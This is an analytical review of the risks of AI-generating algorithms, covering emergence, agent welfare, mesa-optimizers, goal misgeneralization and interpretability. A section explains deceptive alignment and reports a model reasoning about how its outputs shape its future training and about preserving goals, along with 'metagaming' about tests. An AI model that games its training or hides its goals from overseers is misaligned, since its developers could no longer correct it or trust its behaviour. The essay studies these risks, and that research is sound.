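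A generator that writes code can create a far wider range of tasks. In OMNI-EPIC (2024), by Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Clune, a language model suggests a new task based on which ones the agents have already learned or failed, then writes a program for the simulated world, including the reward. A language model also evaluates whether the task is interestingly different from earlier ones. This partly answers the question Clune had left open of what the generator should aim for. A model trained on what people write about games can be expected to classify an endless series of platform games as repetitive, even if each game scored as new on a numerical measure of novelty.

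DeepMind's Genie models are closer to Clune's idea of a neural network that generates the world itself. The first, from 2024, learned from videos of platform games without any record of which buttons the players had pressed. Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a world that a user can move around in and that stays consistent for a few minutes. Later that year DeepMind reported that SIMA 2, an agent built on its language model Gemini, could follow instructions in worlds that Genie 3 had just generated, and could improve by practising there. Genie 3 supplied only the worlds, so Gemini had to set the practice tasks and estimate the rewards. The worlds also don't stay consistent for long enough to practise most of what people do at work.

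For language models, an environment is more often software with a bug to fix and tests that check the repair. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models, all trained by reinforcement learning in many environments. When Bercovich and colleagues retrained their smaller model on software tasks, it made 32 attempts at each problem and could take up to 200 turns. Companies now build and sell such environments, and AI builds some of them too. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, trained its V3.2 model in 2025 partly on more than 1,800 environments built by an automated pipeline.

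AI companies now use automatically generated environments to help train widely used models, though people still mostly decide which skills the environments should teach. Hoppmann and Scholz call research on generating environments very sparse. That may be fair to academic meta-learning, but it leaves out much of what AI companies are doing.

### Starting from human data

Clune's 2019 plan was to start with very little. AdA roughly followed this plan because it was trained from scratch, and the Adaptive Agents Team says it was the largest model trained that way with reinforcement learning at the time. DiscoRL's rule also began as a random network. The biggest departure from the original proposal is that OMNI-EPIC, SIMA 2 and the research team built by Liu and colleagues all start from foundation models.

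People chose the transformer, gradient descent and the training data, and the resulting models became far more general than anything POET or XLand produced. This could be seen as a success for the manual path, but Clune described that path as fitting together dozens of components by hand. A few simple components and a great deal of data achieved much more than he expected, and by his own broad definition that outcome looks more like an AI-GA.

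Clune later came to view foundation models as an optional fourth pillar of the AI-GA path. Hughes and colleagues make a similar case in more detail. They argue that open-ended search needs a source of variations and a way to tell which ones are interesting. A foundation model can provide both, since it can make sensible changes to an existing example and has learned what people find interesting. They add that the supply of good human data may run out, which strengthens Clune's point that such systems will need to run their own experiments.

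OMNI-EPIC needs its language model to suggest tasks, write the programs for them and judge whether they are interesting, while the language model could still write code and answer questions about history without OMNI-EPIC. So the generality in these systems comes overwhelmingly from human data, and the outer search adds to it. The "component" reading describes current research well, and it may describe future research even better if generated environments take over more of the training. But it overstates the AI-GA path's role in how AI became general.

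### Less alien starting points

The shift matters for safety because much of the concern about AI-GAs involved minds that develop without contact with human culture. An agent evolved from scratch in a simulated world might have no concept of a promise or an injury, and people would have to infer its goals by studying its behaviour or its network. A foundation model already represents these concepts in some form, because predicting human text requires them. People can give it instructions in ordinary language and can often read its plans. A generator that relies on human ideas of interestingness is also more likely to produce tasks that people can recognise and check.

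This is a real but limited advantage. A model can learn what honesty is without behaving honestly. Human writing also contains plenty of lying and manipulation, so a model can learn those concepts along with the ones we want it to have.

Further training can also take a system a long way from its human starting point. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned from the games of strong human players and then improved through self-play. Hughes and colleagues note that it found winning moves that professionals would have been very unlikely to play. The training rewarded only winning, so nothing in it favoured moves that people would find natural. This was harmless in Go, and people learned from the moves. Reinforcement learning in generated environments could also take a language model far from its human starting point if it rewards only completing the task. The protection that a human starting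 point gives therefore depends on how much of this training follows and what it rewards. Nobody has yet run the outer search for long enough, on a general enough system, to find out what it would produce.

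## Why did its own proponent call it the more dangerous path?

Clune set out his worries in a short section near the end of the 2019 paper. He left aside whether anyone should build general AI at all, and concentrated on the risks of growing it by automated search. They come to roughly five claims:

1. General AI could emerge suddenly. An AI-GA aims to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than us. The process may need several ingredients at once, so a project could get nowhere for years and then take off when someone adds the last one.
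2. Its values are less likely to match ours. People who build a machine piece by piece decide more of what goes into it. In an AI-GA the search settles these things, under incentives whose effects researchers routinely fail to foresee.
3. The fastest recipe may also be a nasty one. Evolution relied on ruthless competition, and a simulated world that copied it could favour agents that deceive and attack each other. If competition is the quickest route, or people merely think it is, some of them will be tempted to use it.
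4. We would understand the result less. Building something teaches us how it works, so engineers would know roughly what each module was for. A search would hand over one very large black box.
5. The search itself might cause suffering, as evolution did on its way to human intelligence.

Clune's conclusion is comparative, so it isn't enough to show that an AI-GA would be dangerous. The manual path has to be safer.

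The claim about values is an empirical claim about control. It would gain support if agents produced by an outer search pursued unintended goals more often than equally capable agents that people had trained directly, and lose support if designers could steer both equally well. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) offers a reason to expect a difference: a fixed reward gives some basis for predicting what a system will tend to do, and an open-ended search lacks that basis. But a fixed reward is a rather unreliable basis for prediction, as Clune's own point about surprised researchers implies. His comparison also assumes that people on the manual path would put the values in by hand, whereas today's leading models get theirs largely from training.

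The claim about competition includes one prediction about how training shapes agents and another about what people will be tempted to do. Evidence that competitive worlds produce more deceptive agents would support the first prediction. But people would no longer be tempted to use competitive worlds if they all knew that cooperative ones produced equally capable agents just as fast.

To test the claim about opacity, researchers could spend the same effort studying a system found by search and a hand-designed one of equal ability, and see which they could predict better. Clune concedes that even the networks of 2019, which he calls tiny and simple, were inscrutable black boxes, and that larger hand-built ones might become so hard to understand that any extra opacity in an AI-GA would no longer matter. He expects people to work out a lot about such systems eventually, but this might take many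 years, and for safety people need to understand them around the time they become very powerful. The opacity claim therefore depends on the one about sudden emergence. If progress is gradual, researchers have more time to study each system before the next one arrives.

### Could it happen overnight?

Clune's example is the science-fiction scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find they have created sentient life. He thought this was unlikely soon and expected many signs of progress first. He also thought a large jump could come when nobody believed an AI-GA was in sight. These statements are a bit hard to reconcile, and they make the forecast difficult to refute, since we would expect a long run of failures if one ingredient were still missing.

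The forecast also combines some ideas that don't always go together. A runaway process feeds on its own results, but it can do so slowly and while everyone watches. Whether a jump surprises people depends partly on what they were measuring.

Some of the clearest jumps come from artificial life. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random characters. The computer repeatedly joined two programs into one that could overwrite itself, ran it, and split it in two again. Nothing rewarded copying, yet in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took hold within 16,000 rounds, and they spread abruptly. In a few runs with the same settings, this happened almost at once by chance.

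The team recognised a takeover by how far they could compress the soup, because many copies of one program compress to a small size. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested for copying directly. They placed a program next to random noise, ran the pair, moved the copy next to fresh noise, and checked whether the program survived five rounds. This test can catch a self-replicator that dies out before taking over.

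In a variant of the soup, the first self-replicator appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. When Knierim and colleagues instead generated programs at random from a well-chosen mix of characters, it took only about 94,000. The first replicator could therefore arise without interaction between programs, though it needed interaction to spread.

So some of the suddenness came from the measure, and a better measure could have given a warning. But the researchers had to know they were looking for self-copying, and nobody has an equivalent test for early signs of general intelligence. These soups are also far from AI, even when they include problems to solve. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026), programs that solved polynomials got to interact more often, and over a million rounds copying and problem-solving emerged together from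 random code.

Meta-learning provides a closer parallel. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) describes networks that memorised their training tasks when given too few. Above a certain number of tasks, they became much better at learning from data they had never seen. The change was sharp on two collections of handwritten characters and much smoother on pictures of clothing. So the kind of threshold Clune imagined can exist, at least in small systems.

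The larger systems that come closest to his proposal haven't shown a jump in capability. POET never went beyond obstacle courses, and AdA's progress levelled off. This is only weak evidence against such a jump, because neither system combined all three pillars.

Jumps also happen on the ordinary path. A language model's average error falls smoothly as it gets bigger, but particular skills can arrive abruptly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found such abrupt gains during the training of Pythia, a family of small language models. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can end up on opposite sides of a jump because of their random seeds. The split persists on continuous measures, so it isn't just an artifact of pass-or-fail scoring. But the evidence is mixed. The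 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. These jumps are also in single skills, and many small jumps at different times can add up to a smooth curve.

Clune contrasted AI-GAs with programs that recognise images, play Go or generate text. He said those programs would not suddenly become sentient, however much computation they used. Nobody has settled whether language models are sentient, but text generation has produced the most general AI so far, which makes it an awkward example of work that couldn't surprise us.

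### A runaway process with people watching

The evaluator METR tracks mainstream progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

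That is extremely fast, but people can plot it and extrapolate. In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model scored around 12 hours, up from about five, and Cotra decided the guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The guess now looks quite close to METR's November figure, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

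Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on several measures around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. These models, which work through a problem at length before answering, look like a mild version of Clune's missing ingredient, one that sped up progress without producing general AI overnight.

The measurements would not catch everything. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so a leap on the chart can partly reflect the scale.

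A larger problem is that time horizons work best for tasks a computer can check. Naam (2026) found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, horizons projected from benchmarks were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure for its own internal work. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Still, the models had improved in a year from clearly below METR's bar to borderline. If AI's ability to do something like choose research directions did jump, these charts would be a poor way to detect it.

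The runaway part of Clune's claim has turned out to apply to the mainstream path as well. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

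Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a far bigger change underneath. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both labour and experiments. If these matter about equally, speeding up discovery by some factor through labour alone requires that factor squared:

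labour speed-up ≈ (2 to 3)² ≈ 4 to 9

Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on roughly tenfold. This estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to the roughly twelvefold figure that Anthropic's staff have informally reported. If it is right, a capability index can show little unusual change while AI takes over most of the research work.

Clune imagined a scientist who learns what has happened only afterwards. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, know their work is speeding up, and METR, an outside evaluator, has estimated by how much. The public knows less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

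A search that started from scratch would still be worse in one respect, because agents in an artificial world may do nothing worth testing until quite late. Language models became useful, and people began testing them, long before they could do a day's work. Clune's warning about sudden emergence therefore seems reasonable for the pure form of his proposal, but considerably weaker for the systems people are building now, which start from foundation models.

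### Suffering during the search

The moral claim about suffering depends on whether the agents an AI-GA creates can feel, which is unsettled. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years of animal life to produce human intelligence, and much of that life involved hunger, injury and fear. An AI-GA modelled on evolution would create huge numbers of agents and put them in difficult worlds where most fail. If these agents can feel, researchers could repeat some of that suffering in beings they never meant to keep.

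Clune thinks we have no good reason to rule out feeling in sufficiently complex artificial agents. He imagines simulating a human brain and body down to every subatomic particle, and thinks the simulation would probably feel what the person feels. The philosopher John Searle answered arguments of this kind by saying that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Even if Clune is right, we can infer very little from an exact simulation of a person about whether a small network that controls a two-legged walker feels anything.

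The main objection is that a search needs agents to fail, and an agent can fail without suffering. POET's walkers, for example, lose points when they fall. But a negative score can't be what makes an agent suffer, because adding 1,000 points to every agent's total would make the scores positive without changing their ranking.

This seems right, but the worry remains. Evolution selected for the number of surviving offspring, which isn't itself painful, yet animals came to feel pain, presumably because it helped them avoid injury and learn from it. An outer search that designs its agents' learning rules could produce something similar without anyone intending it. This is a reason, which Clune doesn't spell out, to think the problem applies especially to AI-GAs.

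Work on AI welfare since 2019 has made it a little easier to assess whether an AI is conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) drew up a list of indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checked several systems against it, including AdA. They judged that no AI of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met the indicators. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) argued that conscious AI is a realistic possibility in the near future and that companies should start assessing their models for signs of consciousness.

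It might be easier to judge whether an agent grown from scratch feels pain than whether a language model does. Language models learn from human descriptions of pain, so their talk of being in pain is weak evidence that they feel it. An agent that had never encountered human behaviour but still guarded an injured limb, or gave up rewards to avoid a harmless signal that had once come before damage, would provide better evidence, though not proof.

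Clune asks whether we should ban algorithms that create suffering and work instead on AI-GAs that don't, and he leaves the question open. Nothing known about POET's walkers or AdA seems to justify a ban on systems like them. The case for caution grows as the agents become more complex and more numerous, because even a small chance that each one suffers adds up over billions of agents. Assessing only the finished AI would miss the agents discarded along the way, so researchers would have to test samples of them during the search.

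## Do learning loops inside learning loops produce agents with their own goals?

Clune's claim that an AI-GA's values are less likely to match ours depends on the assumption that the agents it grows will pursue goals that can differ from what the search rewarded. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three things. The ideal objective is what the experimenter hopes to get from the search, which normally includes not causing harm. The explicit incentives are what the search selects for. The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

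Biological evolution illustrates how the ideal objective, the explicit incentives and the agent incentives can differ. If someone had set evolution up to produce beneficial general intelligence, that would be the ideal objective. The explicit incentives were to survive and reproduce, which have no obvious connection with either intelligence or benefit. The agent incentives are human desires such as hunger, which tended to help our ancestors survive and reproduce but don't always do so now. In rich countries, more people die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

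In ordinary directed search, the explicit incentive usually translates the ideal objective fairly directly. For example, someone who wants a good image classifier rewards accuracy. An open-ended search rewards something like novelty or survival, so its explicit incentives differ from the ideal objective by design.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) analysed how the agents' goals could then also differ from the explicit incentives. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimizer, because people chose its shape to keep water in and the cap itself doesn't search. Training is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights, and its objective is called the base objective.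 Sometimes the network that training finds may be an optimizer too, for instance because it has learned to plan. Such a network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" comes from a Greek word for below, as the opposite of "meta"). Nobody wrote down its objective, the mesa-objective, which is whatever happened to produce good scores in training.

| Ecoffet and colleagues | Hubinger and colleagues | In an AI-GA |
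|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | The programmers' intended goal | Safe general AI |
| Explicit incentives | Base objective | For example, success in new and learnable worlds |
| Agent incentives | Mesa-objective, if the agent is an optimizer | Whatever the agents come to pursue |

Outer alignment means closing the gap between the intended goal and the base objective, and inner alignment the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The match in the table's last row is rough, because an agent can behave as if it had a goal without running any internal search.

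### When does training produce an optimizer?

The main condition Hubinger and colleagues give is that the tasks vary. Training can tune an agent's habits for each situation, or it can build an agent that works out what to do once it faces the situation. Habits are good enough for tic-tac-toe. But when situations vary a lot, training has to spread its tuning over all of them, whereas a general search procedure works in every one.

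They sketch this with a toy model. Let P be the total optimization that training can apply, in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Let N be the number of situations that need completely different behaviour. The agent does x bits of optimization for itself in each situation, and it costs training f(x) bits to build an agent that can do this. Then:

optimization per situation = (P − f(x)) / N + x

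Suppose, for illustration, that P is 1,000 and f(x) is x². With two situations, the best value of x is 1, so nearly all the effort goes into habits. With ten, it is 5. With fifty, it is 25, and training uses 625 of its 1,000 bits to build the optimizer. The model assumes that no habit is useful in more than one situation, which is plainly too strong. Hubinger and colleagues say that their model rests on many questionable simplifications.

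Memory should also favour mesa-optimizers, because an agent that can store intermediate results can search for longer. Large networks should favour them too. A pressure towards simple solutions should have the same effect, because a procedure for finding a way through any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Penalising the agent for using computing time should make internal search less likely, but it might also push any optimizer that did arise towards an easily computed proxy for the base objective.

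An AI-GA meets several of these conditions by design. Its environment generator is supposed to produce great variety, its outer loop selects agents for how well they learn, and many of those agents need memory to learn within a task. It also gives up two of the remedies Hubinger and colleagues suggest, keeping the tasks narrow and hard-coding the search procedure so that people can specify its objective. They thought work on recurrent meta-learning was closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research of the time.

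How the inner loop gets its goal depends on the type of meta-learning. In MAML, the inner loop uses gradient descent on a loss function, so whoever wrote the loss chose that goal. In a recurrent meta-learner, the outer loop shapes both the goal and the procedure for reaching it.

### How two goals can look the same in training

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to go to doors or to red things, and would earn full reward either way until someone put the agent in a maze with blue doors. We can build a similar example with an inner loop.

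Each task has two closed boxes, one containing a yellow ball and the other a blue ball. The agent gets five tries. On each try it opens a box, sees the ball and receives a reward of 1 or 0. The balls stay where they are until the task ends. In training, the reward is always 1 for the yellow ball and 0 for the blue one.

The outer loop looks for the weights that give the highest average total reward. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose it adjusts a single weight, w, between 0 and 1:

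J(w) = average over tasks of (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)

Within a task, w stays fixed and only the agent's memory changes. After each try, the agent computes a success signal g from the reward r and from y, which is 1 if the ball was yellow and 0 if it was blue:

gₜ = (1 − w) × rₜ + w × yₜ

In the inner update, the agent opens the same box again if g is above ½ and switches to the other one otherwise. It decides based on reward when w = 0 and based on colour when w = 1.

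In training, r and y are equal on every try, so w makes no difference to g. Every agent gets the first try right half the time and the other four right every time, so J = 4.5 for any w. The slope of J in w is therefore zero, and the final value of w depends on things unrelated to the reward, such as its starting value.

If the blue ball is rewarded instead, agents with w below ½ still average 4.5. An agent with w above ½ gets 1 if it happens to open the blue box first, but then it moves to the yellow box and stays there, getting nothing more. It averages 0.5, whereas opening boxes at random would average 2.5. It does worse than chance because it still learns to stay at the yellow box as quickly as before.

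The outer loop could have prevented this if a few training tasks had rewarded blue. If the share of such tasks is p, the colour-following agent averages 4.5 − 4p, so with 2% of them it gets 4.42 and training slightly favours the other agent. The variety of an AI-GA's worlds could therefore help with inner alignment, though it also makes optimizers more likely. But a generator that selects worlds for being new and learnable won't necessarily separate reward from every proxy for it, and people would struggle to list the proxies in advance.

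The agent with the boxes is an inner learner, because experience within a task changes what it does. It isn't an inner optimizer, because it follows a two-line rule and never compares plans. An optimizer would predict the results of different plans and choose the one that led to the most yellow. An optimizer with a stable goal would be much more worrying than an agent with a bad rule about boxes, because it would keep pursuing yellow in new worlds and as it learned more, and might find ways to get it that never came up in training, such as painting things.

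### What researchers have found inside trained agents

The evidence that outer loops produce inner learners is strong. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared recurrent meta-learners with the best possible learner on 14 simple kinds of task. In ten, the agent had to predict the next item in a random sequence, and the other four were games with two slot machines.

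The best possible learner here is Bayes-optimal. It starts out knowing how common each version of the task is, updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, and acts to get the highest expected return. For example, suppose every payout rate for a slot machine is equally likely at the start. After s wins and f losses, the estimated chance of a win on the next try is (s + 1) / (s + f + 2), so three wins and one loss give two-thirds. The optimal player needs to remember only each machine's wins and losses, but it must also weigh the value of exploring.

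Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks per task on episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal players, and in sample runs they carried on doing so for 30 steps. The team also looked inside. They trained another small network to translate one player's internal states into the other's, and then checked whether the translated states led to the same outputs. Translating from the meta-learner to the optimal player worked very well. It worked less well in reverse, probably because the meta-learners still recorded the order of events that an optimal player can ignore. (Similar internal states are weak evidence by themselves, since in the slot-machine games even untrained networks looked similar by that measure.)

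This is weaker evidence about goals than it might seem. "Optimal" here means optimal for the training tasks, and in the example with the boxes both the reward-following and the colour-following agent are optimal in training, so both would pass a comparison like this. The slot machines also had nothing like a yellow ball that an agent could confuse with the reward. Mikulik and colleagues add that the results may not hold in harder tasks, where training may never reach the optimal strategy, and they call for more research on what training produces instead.

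A Bayes-optimal agent also treats unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds, which could be dangerous outside its training tasks. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) proposes changes to meta-training that make agents sensitive to risk and to their own lack of knowledge. The tests were basic decision-making experiments, but they suggest that designers can use the outer loop to influence an inner learner's attitudes.

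In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The classic demonstration uses CoinRun, a platform game from the ProcGen collection. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin, the only source of reward, always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in only about 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

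In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, they went for the gem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced these agents, with no outer loop. So goal misgeneralization doesn't require nested loops. It doesn't require an inner optimizer either, since the CoinRun agent may have learned little more than a habit of running to the right.

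Sokoban provides better evidence of internal search. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so thinking ahead helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game over 250 million steps. Its designers gave it three rounds of computation before each move, but no model of the game and no planning procedure.

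Bush and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to look for plans in the agent. Each probe read the part of the agent's memory that corresponded to one square of the board and predicted which way, if any, the agent would next push a box off that square. The probes had only 160 adjustable numbers, so they could do little computation themselves. They did far better than similar probes that read the board directly, which means the agent already held information about pushes it would make much later.

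When drawn as arrows on the board, these predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. The agent extended the paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time. In one level it began with a short route, dropped it as unworkable and built a longer one. The team could steer the agent by altering the plans inside its network. The plans emerged during training at about the same time as the agent began to play better with extra thinking time.

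This comes close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by a mesa-optimizer, and it fits their conditions of varied levels, a memory and spare computation. But the agent planned to put boxes on targets, which is what it was rewarded for. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce a planner nobody designed, but it doesn't show that the planner has a goal of its own. Since the agent played only one game, we also can't tell whether its goal would stay the same in other settings.

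### An agent that thinks about its own training

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment. A mesa-optimizer that understood it was in training could behave as its trainers wanted so that training would not change its objective, then pursue that objective once nobody could modify it. To do this, it would have to reason about how its actions affect its own training.

In October 2026, researchers at the AI evaluator Apollo Research described transcripts from standard behavioural tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026). The model occasionally considered that developers might train on its outputs and so shape future models, even in tests that didn't mention training or future models. In some cases it reasoned that training could reinforce a misaligned action and make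 similar ones more likely later. In others it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future situations, and factored this into its decision about how to act.

GLM-5.3 appeared to think that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers intended, so these examples don't show deception. Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could let a model preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, where models come to reason at length about what will earn reward. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming" and found elaborate forms of it by the end of capabilities training. It was sometimes so convoluted that researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in a test. A model can also be wrong about what earns reward. For instance, it can correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that the test rewards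 following every instruction.

An occasional line of reasoning falls far short of a stable goal. But GLM-5.3 has one important ingredient of deceptive alignment even though it did not come from an AI-GA, which counts somewhat against Clune's view that his own path is the more dangerous one.

An agent grown from scratch might even be less able to deceive its trainers, because it may have no way to find out about the outer loop. A language model can read about how people train language models, whereas early humans, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, couldn't have worked out from what they saw that DNA existed. Because early humans didn't know evolution's objective, they couldn't adopt it as their own and relied on proxies such as hunger and pain. Goal misgeneralization therefore seems a more immediate worry than deception for pure AI-GAs.

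Much of the argument about where agent incentives come from is still qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on several models and training setups. Researchers would need something similar for an AI-GA, where the pressures act through two loops and are probably harder to trace.

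### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Humans are the standard example of mesa-optimizers with the wrong objective. Many people use their evolved brains to plan not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this sort of mismatch is likely because other objectives can take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, which takes far more computation than avoiding pain. They present evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny.

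Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, examined the analogy between evolution and the development of general AI in 2021. He expected people to write general AI's learning algorithm themselves, whereas evolution had to find the brain's, so nothing in the process would correspond to evolution's outer loop.

Quintin Pope made a related argument in 2023. Evolution could change only the genome, which is far too small to specify what an adult brain will contain. Gradient descent directly adjusts the weights that produce an AI's behaviour throughout training, so it should have much more control over what the AI ends up pursuing.

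Pope also questioned what modern human behaviour demonstrates. People who love ice cream grew up in a world that had it, and their brains learned to like it there rather than in the ancestral environment. On this view, a modern human is more like a new training run in a new environment than like a trained agent whose goals lead to the wrong behaviour after release. The CoinRun agent is an example of the latter, because its training ended before anyone moved the coin.

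These seem like good reasons not to use evolution to predict what ordinary AI training will do. They apply much less to AI-GAs, which Clune deliberately modelled on evolution. If the outer loop selects architectures and learning rules, and each agent then learns over a long life, the outer loop, like evolution, shapes the agent's final goals only indirectly and may get just one score per lifetime to correct them. Pope's point about ice cream then becomes a warning, because an AI-GA's agents would keep learning after they left their simulated worlds and could pick up goals in the real world that the outer loop had never scored.

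How far this applies depends on the system. In the networks that Mikulik and colleagues studied, the outer loop adjusted the weights directly, with nothing like a genome in between, and each lifetime lasted 20 steps. DiscoRL resembles evolution more closely, because its search changes only the learning rule.

Unlike natural evolution, researchers can also look inside the agents, test them in worlds that separate reward from its proxies, and change what the outer loop selects for. Deliberate selection can work quickly even on evolved animals. Ecoffet and colleagues mention an experiment in which breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations.

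### Should we want the goals to match?

Ecoffet and colleagues think that diverging from the outer objective can be good. Reason evolved because it helped our ancestors survive, but people have since used it to examine their own desires and to build cultures that value love, justice and creativity. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would drop most of these as inefficient. In their view, nearly everything of moral worth exists because humans came to care about more than what evolution selected for.

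If the designers of an open-ended search reward survival only because they expect it to lead to intelligence, they have no reason to want the finished agents to value survival above all else. An agent whose goal matched that reward perfectly, which is called inner alignment, could be extremely dangerous. Aiming for such a match, as is usual, makes more sense when the reward is a serious attempt to describe what people want.

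But the human example shows only that divergence turned out well by human standards. A species that had diverged in a different direction would probably approve of its own values too. If agents produced by an AI-GA outgrew their incentives, they might come to value things that are worthless or harmful to us. Ecoffet and colleagues see fairly strong philosophical support for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of any level of intelligence could pursue almost any goal, even one as pointless as making paperclips.

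They suggest a lot may depend on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If moral realism is correct, agents that reason well might be more likely to reach the same moral judgements we do. This would help, but probably not enough, because an agent could know what was right and still not care. Designers who want their agents to outgrow a crude incentive would still need some influence over what the agents value instead.

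## Are learned architectures and learning rules harder to understand than learned weights?

People who want to check or change what an agent values need some idea of how it works inside. Clune expected agents produced on the AI-GA path to be harder to understand. But the leading models on the ordinary path also get their weights from training, and nobody fully understands those weights either. His claim is therefore about how much harder agents are to understand when a search finds their architectures and learning rules as well as their weights.

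Learned architectures and learning rules could make AI systems harder to understand in three ways. The architecture might be unlike anything researchers have studied. The learning rule might be one nobody wrote. And the agents might keep changing as they learn, so that even a complete study of an agent today wouldn't let us predict what it will do next year.

### How readable are ordinary trained networks?

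Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by what happens inside it. For years, many researchers thought individual units, or neurons, mixed too many concepts together to be studied directly. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network without enough neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same ones. Researchers therefore often trained a second network to separate the concepts, and studied that instead.

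In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread this evidence and that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), Cammarata's essay estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

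*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion, adds that only a few neurons matter at any moment. The team took a model divided into experts, like the one NVIDIA shrank, and kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the model was using. The model's average error rose by 2.9%. inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A bigger model therefore has more neurons to interpret, even if each one is clear.

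Researchers at Anthropic reached a similar view by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In one language model, a neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented something related to that fact.

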